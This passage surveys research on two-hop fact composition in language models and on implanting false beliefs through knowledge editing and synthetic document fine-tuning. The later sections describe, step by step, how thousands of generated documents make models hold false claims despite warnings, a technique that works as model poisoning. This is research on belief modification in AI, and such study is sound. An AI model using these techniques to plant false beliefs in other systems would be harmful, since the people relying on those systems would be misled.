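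Some models struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, which Allen-Zhu and Li began, tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights after pretraining on at least a trillion tokens. Each prompt contained the birth years of three people and matched each of three others to one of them with the same birth year. For example, a prompt might include the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model had to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The largest standard transformers were right about 50% of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. Some two-hop failures may therefore have little to do with how a model stores facts.

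### One invented fact and one real fact

In the more successful version of the experiment, the second fact was real. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, which mentioned programming languages, countries and other real things. They then asked 63 kinds of question that required combining an invented fact with a real fact about one of those things. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it knew the real fact every time it answered correctly, it combined the two facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both.

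No training text could have linked the made-up person to the creator of the language, so the model must have combined two separately learned facts at least some of the time. The researchers don't know why one real fact makes so much difference, but they ruled out the learning rate, the amount of training and the use of paraphrases as explanations.

#### How a new fact reaches its implications

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt looked for the parts of a model that let it combine facts. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it would say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese.

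They divide the work among three groups of components. One stores the new fact as a change in its weights. Earlier components recognise "John Doe" and pass it on in a form that retrieves the stored fact. Later components take the result, "Tokyo", and look up the language. The only relevant change from fine-tuning is in the first group, because the model already had the other two from pretraining.

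A second set of questions required the new fact for the second lookup. For example, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The researchers kept different layers fixed during fine-tuning and measured the average number of wrong answers the model ranked above the right one.

| Layers that could not change | New fact needed first (John Doe lives in Tokyo) | New fact needed second (Tokyo's mayor is John Doe) |
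|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All, so that the model learned nothing | 9.3 | 9.5 |

When asked directly, the model recalled the new fact perfectly as long as training could change some of its layers. Direct questions therefore could not show which layers had learned the fact, but those layers determined which two-hop questions the model could answer. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in both early and late layers, so the model can use it as either the first or the second step of a two-hop question.

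Balesni and colleagues may have failed when they chose the layers themselves partly because they put the second facts in layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model, whereas the facts that OLMo could use for a second lookup were in its last eight layers. The two experiments used different models and measures, so this is only a possibility. Feng and colleagues also report that training on a new fact generalized to its implications only at some learning rates.

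#### Facts before their implications

Feng and colleagues suspected that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. If it has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the sentence "John Doe speaks Japanese", it can either memorise the new sentence or learn to derive it from the earlier fact. If the sentence about his language comes first, the model does not yet have the fact it would need to derive it.

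In one experiment, researchers gave each city a random animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, the fact that John Doe "dax" Tokyo implies that John Doe "wug" the tiger. Models learned facts and implications about one group of people, then only facts about a second group. They were much better at inferring the second group's animals when they had learned the first group's facts before the implications, or the two mixed together, than when they had learned the implications first. All the models had learned the first group's facts and implications equally well.

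The researchers then tried to isolate what the implications had taught the model. They trained one model on facts F and then on their implications, and trained another on facts F′, which assigned the same people to different cities. They added the weight changes from the implications to the second model:

new weights = weights after F′ + (weights after F and its implications − weights after F)

The second model had never seen an implication of F′. Before the researchers added the weight changes, it ranked about nine wrong animals above the right one, and afterwards only about one. When they instead added the changes from a model trained on the implications alone, it still ranked more than eight wrong animals above the right one. The first set of changes therefore contained a method for getting from a city to its animal that worked on other facts. It also contained some memorised answers,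 because the model ranked the animals implied by F higher than before. This experiment tested only a single step from each fact, which is much simpler than the consequences of a false claim taught through many documents.

### Why the second lookup fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the failure in a small model whose training data they controlled completely. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them, then trained an eight-layer model from scratch on all the facts and on 273,600 two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts, called isolated facts below, never appeared in a two-hop example.

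| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop examples | Used in two-hop examples | Perfect accuracy on new combinations |
| Isolated | Used in two-hop examples | Partial success, which came later |
| Used in two-hop examples | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The model knew each individual fact in the table. Its success at combining two facts depended on whether the second fact had been part of a two-hop example in training.

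To find out why, Zhang and colleagues converted the model's activations into words at each layer. The model had usually identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer began to rise after that. The lower layers therefore seem to do the first lookup and the upper layers the second.

They then checked whether the fifth layer represented an entity the same way regardless of which fact had led to it. In a two-hop question with Estonia as the bridge entity, this would mean replacing the activations for Estonia with those from a different fact about Estonia. Early in training, this replacement usually made the answer wrong. It stopped doing so first for facts from the two-hop examples and later for isolated facts. Accuracy on new combinations of facts rose at about the same times. A consistent representation explains why an isolated fact can work as the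 first fact in a two-hop question.

The problem with the second fact comes from how the model learns it. When it trains on "the capital of Estonia is Tallinn", the lower layers do the whole lookup, and "Tallinn" is already present halfway through the layers. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output, so they aren't trained to get from "Estonia" to "Tallinn". A two-hop question requires them to do this, because the model doesn't find "Estonia" until its lower layers have finished. The upper layers can do the second lookup only for facts that appeared in two-hop training examples.

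Two results support this explanation. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final activations almost perfectly from those at the fifth layer, as we would expect if the upper layers do little more than produce the output. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. The researchers also gave the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, supplying the entity and relation as activations instead of words. This substantially raised accuracy on the failing questions, although the training included no two-hop questions. This result is stronger evidence than the linear formula because the researchers changed the supposed cause and accuracy improved.

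The same pattern appears in the larger models of Balesni and colleagues. These models failed on fully invented questions, which combined two isolated facts, but sometimes succeeded on partly invented ones, which combined an isolated fact with a real one that the model might already have used for second lookups. OLMo, however, could sometimes use a newly taught fact second, while Zhang and colleagues' small model could not do this with its isolated facts. Fine-tuning had also written the new fact into OLMo's last layers, where a second lookup could reach it. So a model can sometimes use an isolated fact, depending on where training stores it.

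### Practice with particular people

If a model needs practice in combining facts, developers might provide it during pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this using 100,000 invented people like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They gave each person a friend and an enemy so they could ask questions such as when someone's friend was born. The training text included five varied biographies of each person, but only some people also appeared in sentences that combined two facts. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the people in those sentences. They then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on people who had never appeared in such a sentence.

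They compared nine kinds of additional text, written either as ordinary sentences or as triples of subject, relation and object. Only some named the friend. The table shows the results for four of the nine kinds in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

| Additional pretraining text | Two-hop questions, people who appeared in it | Two-hop questions, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
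| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that leave out the friend's name | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

With the mixture in the last row, the model still answered 82% of single questions about the other people correctly, so missing facts can't explain a score of 1%. A model with a Llama-style design gave similar results. None of the models could answer three-hop questions about anyone.

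The high scores may come from memorisation rather than from combining facts. A sentence that gives the birthday of Anya's friend without naming him links Anya directly to that birthday, which the model can memorise as another fact about her. This would explain why sentences that named the friend did not help on their own. Karmim and colleagues also think the models learned associations about particular people, not a general method.

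Karmim and colleagues show that adding practice at combining facts about some people need not help a model do so for others, at least in small models trained on two kinds of relationship. They conclude that a model can't combine facts about people unless it has seen them in such combinations during pretraining. This is too strong as a general rule, because Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of a made-up programmer's favourite language, even though Balesni and colleagues' programmers had appeared in no pretraining text.

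### Running the same layers twice

If the lower layers store a fact that the upper layers can't use, a model could send the bridge entity through the lower layers again. A looped transformer does this by running the same layers two or more times, feeding each pass's output into the next. The first pass can find "Estonia", and the second can look up its capital with the same weights the model uses to answer the direct question.

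Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. This looped model correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was isolated and 84% of those in which both facts were. The standard model had been near chance on these questions. On sentences about real entities from Wikidata, a large public database, the looped model scored 79% and 66%. Looped models based on Llama scored lower, but still far above chance.

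#### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Looping alone does not always enable a model to combine facts. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) tested a looped model on two separate networks of 500 invented entities, with 5,000 facts in each. The model was trained on all the facts, but its two-hop training questions covered only the first network. On new two-hop questions, it scored 71.1% for the first network and 8.3% for the second.

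The failure was not in the first lookup, because after the first pass the model gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both networks. But the activations were not much like the ones the model normally receives when it reads that entity's name, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

Fu and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations between the two passes without any further training:

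new activations = (1 − α) × old activations + α × input form of the most probable entity

The input form (its embedding) is the list of numbers the model starts with when it reads the entity's name. Accuracy on the second network rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and approached 100% with α at about 0.5.

This is good evidence for Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that an entity can be in a form suitable for output but not for input. It also shows that a bridge entity may be easy to read from a model's activations but hard for the model to use, although Mehri and Schütze found that linearly readable facts generalise better after fine-tuning. The adjustment has the same effect inside the model as writing the name down in a chain of thought. Fu and colleagues built on this result to design DiscoLoop, which passes along both the activations and the input form of the predicted word, and it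 reached nearly perfect accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' looped model did not need this correction, probably because its task was easier. They supplied 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact that could appear in them, whereas Fu and colleagues supplied two. The isolated facts in Zhang and colleagues' data were also scattered through a single network, so most of their entities had appeared in other two-hop examples.

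#### When the model has to predict every word

Both experiments trained models only to predict the answer, but ordinary training requires a model to predict every word. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They used networks like those of Fu and colleagues but wrote the facts as short sentences. A standard transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop all correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about the second network, whether they were trained to predict every word or only the answers. DiscoLoop's earlier success therefore did not extend to this format.

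Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that feed the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. When trained only on answers, two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% and stayed near that level. When trained on every word, one of those two never rose above 1%.

The failure occurs because ordinary training pushes the model to predict a relation after a description such as "Russ's spouse's", where the next word is "birthplace". To answer a two-hop question, the model should instead represent Hay at this point. When the researchers removed this one prediction from the training objective, the failing version's accuracy rose to peaks of between 81% and 98%, but later fell to 13% or less.

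Another version has separate activations for the bridge entity, which next-word prediction does not interfere with. It did best when trained on every word, with an average peak accuracy of 78%, but its accuracy also declined with further training, to between 14% and 86% depending on the run. During this decline, the models could still recall both facts, but the second lookup failed.

Zhang and Chen propose three conditions for a model to combine two facts successfully. Both lookups should use the computation that answers single questions. The bridge entity should enter the second lookup in the same form it has as an input word. The second pass shouldn't be able to copy an answer from the first, because the model would then no longer be trained to do the lookup. Changing one condition at a time had the effects Zhang and Chen expected, but the conditions don't explain why accuracy declines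 when models train on every word. Their models had only about 3 million weights, so large models trained on much more varied text may behave differently.

Some looped models can answer questions that require more than two hops. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that running the loop more times let models answer questions with more hops than any they had trained on. Running it too many times made the predictions worse, which limited how many hops the models could handle.

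### Real facts and shortcuts

Large commercial models have learned most of their facts from ordinary text, so their success on two-hop questions about the real world is harder to interpret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could identify the year as 1984 and then identify the host. But it could also answer "the United States" without using the year, because her name often appears near those words or because the United States is a likely answer to any question about a country.

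Such shortcuts are common. The researchers checked an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities against Dolma and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared in the same document for 85% of the questions.

#### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a test, SOCRATES, from facts in Wikidata. They started with about 100,000 questions and discarded any whose first entity and answer appeared together, under any of their listed names, in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also removed names that gave away the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington in a question about its country. After they reduced the number of questions about years, 7,232 questions remained.

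The researchers tested 41 models and scored each only on questions for which it knew both individual facts. To exclude guesses, they discarded a right answer if the model also gave it when the question said "the person" instead of a name. They told chat models to fill in a blank without explaining, and discarded right answers if the model first wrote the bridge entity, which links the two facts. Both kinds of discard remove only right answers, so they may make the models look slightly worse than they are.

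| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. SOCRATES has 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge entity and only 166 with a country. Country questions are rare because people and their countries' anthems or codes often appear in the same document. With an even mix, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. When it used a chain of thought, it answered 92.8% of all questions correctly.

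The difference between countries and years is too large to be due to chance in the small sample for countries. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together or in combination more often in pretraining data. The experiments with invented facts make this plausible, since a model should do better if its training already included using a country as the starting point for another lookup. The first lookup also seems to work better for countries, because the researchers could recover the bridge entity from Mistral 7B's activations more often when it was a country.

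The filter can't guarantee that no shortcut remains, because the training text of most of the models is secret. For OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could search all of the text, in the order the model was trained on it. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some stage and a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned both single facts first. A small model can therefore combine real facts that never appeared together in its training text, but it rarely does.

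#### Newer models

By January 2026, the best models could combine real facts much more often. One set of questions from that month links facts through numbers. For example, one question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The experimenter chose pairs of facts that are unlikely to appear together, and types of question where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The table shows each model's best results without a chain of thought.

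| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. These scores cannot be compared with the scores from SOCRATES, which uses different questions and counts only the ones for which a model knows both facts.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did best when the question was followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Claude's to 17% and 5%. The filler contains no useful information, but the model can keep computing while processing it. The filler doesn't let the model send the bridge entity back to its lower layers, so it probably helps by giving the model more chances to do the same lookups.

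Gemini 3 Pro's results are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. The experimenter wrote the start of each reply so that the model would continue with the answer, limited replies to 20 tokens, and marked any returned with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it, but the experimenter estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports this estimate, because a model that was reasoning should have answered many of them.

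A related test compares looking up several facts with using one fact to find another. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Neither number depends on the other, so the model can look up both at once. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the size of the drop suggests that the extra lookup was the main difficulty, even though naming an element from its number is easy on its own.

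#### Longer chains

In a September 2026 comparison on 24 prompts, GPT-6 Astra could often answer questions with roughly four or five hops, and it was at least as accurate as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every prompt. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt. The instructions forbade reasoning, the replies contained none, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens.

Four of the prompts form a series. Each asks the model to identify the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The simplest prompt names the capital, and each of the others adds another step to work out which capital is meant.

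| What the question gives | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube, on which the capital lies | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as we would expect if it was doing the lookups one after another, but the drop from 70% to 62% is small enough to be chance. The 20% in the last row is also weak evidence that Astra completed the chain, because most surnames have four to nine letters, so a guess among the matching elements would often be right. Repeating a prompt 50 times gives a precise result for that prompt but reveals little about other questions, and these four are among the prompts the experimenter found most instructive.

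The experimenter made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop, which would give it another chance to use facts stored in its lower layers. That fits the results from small looped models. But Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can test the same model with and without the loop.

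## Whether a newly taught fact changes answers about its consequences

If a model learns that a bird called the velmick now breeds only in Latvia, it should also change its answer about the capital of the country where the velmick breeds. Models fine-tuned on invented facts often fail to make this kind of inference unless they write out the steps. But most facts have many consequences, and a model may learn some of them directly because a training text states them. Experimenters often teach a model a false claim about a real thing because they know how the model answered before and can tell which answers the teaching has changed.

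### One false claim taught in three ways

Cakes usually bake at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince models that the standard temperature is 450°F.

The simplest way to teach a model a new claim is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model no longer has the claim once the prompt is removed.

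Knowledge editing instead changes a few selected weights. It treats the weights of an MLP, W, as a store that returns a value when given a key. For the cake claim, the key k is the pattern of activations at the end of a phrase such as "the best temperature for baking a cake". The new value v′ makes the model continue with "450°F". The simplest edit of this kind is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights return exactly v′ when given k. For other activations q, the edit changes the output in proportion to kᵀq, which measures how closely q resembles k. A question about preventing burns in a bakery may never produce activations like k, and the edit would then have almost no effect on the answer. Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit refine this formula to protect the model's other knowledge.

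Synthetic document fine-tuning takes much more work. Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 such documents. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model under study on both by next-word prediction.

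### Early edits and their ripple effects

The first experiments found that models often learned a new fact without learning much of what followed from it. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models one-sentence definitions of things newer than their training text. One definition described *Dracula* as a horror drama series, and the model had to choose "scared" from a list to complete "Dracula makes me feel". GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) got 34% of such questions right without the definition, 58% after fine-tuning on it and 60% with it in the prompt.

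Fine-tuning seems nearly as good as prompting by this test, but the definition contained the answers to 92 of the 170 questions. Onoe and colleagues also had models fill in phrases missing from Wikipedia sentences, most of which did not appear in the definition. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Fine-tuning reduced it only from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt reduced it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped much more when the missing phrase did appear in the definition, reducing perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, so it had mostly made the definition's own words more likely.

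Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) studied the other facts that should change after an edit, which they called ripple effects, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also say that Prince is the brother's sibling. Its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change too, because Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers tested only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. The table shows average accuracy for three editing methods in GPT-2.

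| Question after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows logically | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Two hops, with the edited fact first | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Two hops, with the edited fact second | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact about the same subject that should not change | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The model had answered every question in the last row correctly before the edit, so the edits damaged much of its knowledge about the subject. A failure of inference therefore can't be the only cause of the low scores in the other rows. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model had given the old answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or did not answer the question.

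Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave LLaMA an average score 29 percentage points higher than ROME did. Even so, GPT-3 answered only about a third of the logical questions correctly in two of the three data sets, partly because it often declined to answer.

#### Changing what kind of thing something is

If a model learns that something belongs to a new category, many of its answers about that thing's properties should change too. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 edits of this kind, such as teaching the model that a cobra is a dog, then asked multiple-choice questions about properties, such as whether a cobra barks or plays fetch. They separated properties that should change from those that the old and new categories share. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B and for 19 volunteers. Guessing would score about 25% on the property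 questions.

| | New category | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the new category | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Claim in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | Not tested | 86% | 91% |

The unedited model scored below chance on properties that should change because the original property was one of the wrong options. Fine-tuning raised the score to about chance, so it may have weakened the old answer without supplying a new one. Editing did little damage to facts that should stay the same, unlike in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, perhaps because the model only had to recognise the right option.

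Powell and colleagues asked the volunteers to imagine that the cobra was a dog. The volunteers are therefore a fair comparison for the model with the claim in its prompt, which answered correctly about half as often, but not for the edited models, which had to use a change in their weights. The low score for prompting also means that storage can't be the whole problem, because Llama 2 often failed to infer the properties even with the new category in its prompt.

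### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

These experiments compared putting a fact in the prompt with editing the model or briefly training it on a single statement. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made a more even comparison. Gemini 1.5 Flash was either fine-tuned on a collection of texts or given the same texts in its prompt, then scored on the same multiple-choice questions.

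The model answered reverse questions about the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments almost perfectly when it had the texts in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, which is worse than guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the description.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a world of 110 categories based on real ones, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "gruds are abmes" stood for "dogs are mammals". The model again did better on reversed facts and two-step inferences when the texts were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, although the prompt included only about an eighth of the texts because the model did worse with longer prompts. Fine-tuning still beat chance on these reversed facts. Other facts about dogs and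 mammals may have pointed to the right answer, whereas the facts about celebrities were isolated.

For some categories, the texts gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. This test remained hard, and putting the texts in the prompt barely helped. Llama 2 had similar difficulty giving a cobra the properties of a dog.

To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had the model read the texts in its prompt and write down what followed from them. They then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the texts and inferences together often worked better than putting the original texts in the prompt. The inferences added no information beyond the texts, but they stated the consequences in sentences the model could learn directly. After this training, a model may answer an indirect question correctly only because it has memorised a sentence stating the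 consequence.

### Training on thousands of documents

The documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning also state many consequences of a claim. Slocum and colleagues used this method to teach 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit. The claims covered four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
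| After the training cutoff | In January 2025, Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Technical facts that contradict it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

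The researchers tested the consequences of each claim with practical tasks, causal questions and rough numerical estimates. For the cake claim, one practical task was to write code for a smart oven. One causal question was about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would matter. One estimate was of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The researchers used another model to classify each response as fitting the false claim or the true fact, and left out ambiguous responses.

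The table summarises these results and those of several direct challenges to the claim.

| Test | Claim in the prompt | AlphaEdit | Many documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Strong, except for egregious claims | Weak | Strong, except for egregious claims |
| Causal questions and estimates | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Warning that the model was trained on something false | Large drop | Weak | Slight drop |
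| Debate with a model that argues for the truth | Often gave up the claim | Weak | Usually kept the claim |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short phrase with another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each long description into many single-sentence edits. The model could not connect edits that had too little context to the others, and edits with too much context changed the wrong associations. Making more edits for each claim didn't help.

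Scores for events after the training cutoff are also hard to interpret. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were often surprising, so the untrained model already tended to give answers that fitted the false version.

#### Variety in the documents

Slocum and colleagues then kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Using more varied documents made little difference to performance on direct questions about the claim, such as those about the baking temperature, but greatly improved performance on indirect ones.

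The researchers conclude that varied documents make a model integrate a claim into its wider knowledge. This fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which varied text made stored facts usable. But varied documents also cover more of a claim's consequences. The original descriptions included possible implications, and some of the 40,000 documents about hotter ovens may well discuss bakery safety or maintenance. The model could then answer questions about those topics from memory.

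Slocum and colleagues point out that the practical tasks look very different from the training documents. They also report some distant effects. For example, training on the false law of gravity changed estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets. These examples make pure memorisation less likely but don't rule it out. A cleaner test would ask about a consequence after removing every document that states it from the training data.

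A model may also mention the claim just because it has read so much about it. After training on false claims about the drug Relyvrio, one model brought up the drug when asked what to consider in a health policy career. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem. Starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model did not have to predict also helped, because it taught the model to associate the claim with the marker. The final models still mentioned the claims somewhat more often than the original model did, which could have slightly raised their scores on indirect questions.

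The models usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. People can accept for the sake of argument that a cobra is a dog after reading one sentence, so even the successful method is a very inefficient way to teach a fact.

### Whether the model believes the claim

A model might apply a claim without believing it, because it takes the training or the prompt as an instruction to act as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues therefore define belief depth by whether the model uses the claim in related contexts, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement.

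Extra reasoning rarely made a trained model switch between the false and true versions of a claim. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. It switched in no more than 10% of its chains of thought. In one response about baking cakes, it said that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

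#### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Gravity weakens with the square of the distance r between two masses, while the false claim replaced the square with a cube:

true: F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

false: F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong.

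This is an unusually clear case of answers that depend on how the question is asked. The original fact appears in many physics texts and probably remained in the weights alongside the new claim. The model then recalled the false law when solving gravity problems and the true one when asked to find errors. The models in *The Future of Facts* likewise accepted both an old answer and its replacement. The request's hint that the text contained an error may have helped the model reject the false law, but it was not enough on its own, because models trained on more plausible claims usually failed to find the error when prompted the same way.

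#### Belief and pretence

Slocum and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model to pretend a claim was true. The model did well on simple questions but badly when they also asked it to examine its reasoning, which suggests that the document-trained models were doing something other than pretending.

In a separate test, however, Llama 3.3 70B was told to pretend that honey spoils quickly. It scored 100% on four common tests of belief, and nearly as high when the prompt also contained a challenge to the claim. If a model keeps asserting a claim despite a challenge, that is therefore only moderate evidence that it believes the claim.

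Linear probes have the same problem. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the taught claims. Whether the model had learned the claims from documents or had them in its prompt, the probe classified most of them as true, except the most egregious. But prompted models often abandoned their claims under pressure, so the probe may have detected only that a model was treating a claim as true for the moment.

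A stricter probe, trained specifically to detect false claims that researchers had taught the model, identified most of them. When the model had learned the claims from documents, the probe failed on every claim about events after the training cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have doubted the claim, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

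### Learning a claim from text that denies it

Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notices weakened the model's acceptance of egregious claims but had little effect on its acceptance of other claims. When asked, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy.

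Later experiments, in 2026, used much stronger warnings. Researchers wrote documents about six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They added several sentences at the beginning and end saying that the story was made up, and tested each claim with 50 questions. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B answered as if the claims were true.

| What the model received | Answers that fitted the claim |
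|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

This effect, called negation neglect, persisted even when a denial came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. A smaller Qwen model also learned claims as true when the documents labelled them as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true.

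Adding the correction that Noah Lyles won the race reduced the rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked far better, with rates of 0% and 7% in tests of two claims.

Next-word training may explain the difference. If the warning is in another sentence, the model still has to predict "won the 100m" after "Ed Sheeran", and the simplest way is to strengthen that association everywhere. A denial inside the sentence changes the words the model has to predict. The researchers also found that models could learn to reject a claim while still predicting the documents, but that further training tended to undo this.

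Ordinary pretraining must somehow counteract negation neglect, because models correctly describe Harry Potter as fictional. Pretraining data includes many texts that discuss him as a character, and many others about a world without wizards. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim provides far less competing text. Negation neglect therefore shows that warnings are a poor safeguard in this kind of training, but not that models generally ignore denials in their training data.

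Slocum and colleagues found a context that prevented learning. They trained the model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. Without the instruction, the model no longer followed the claim. It had apparently learned the claim as part of a role, an effect that a simple warning did not have.

### Training a model to accept claims in its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a special section of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in that section, then gave it claims that weren't used in the fine-tuning.

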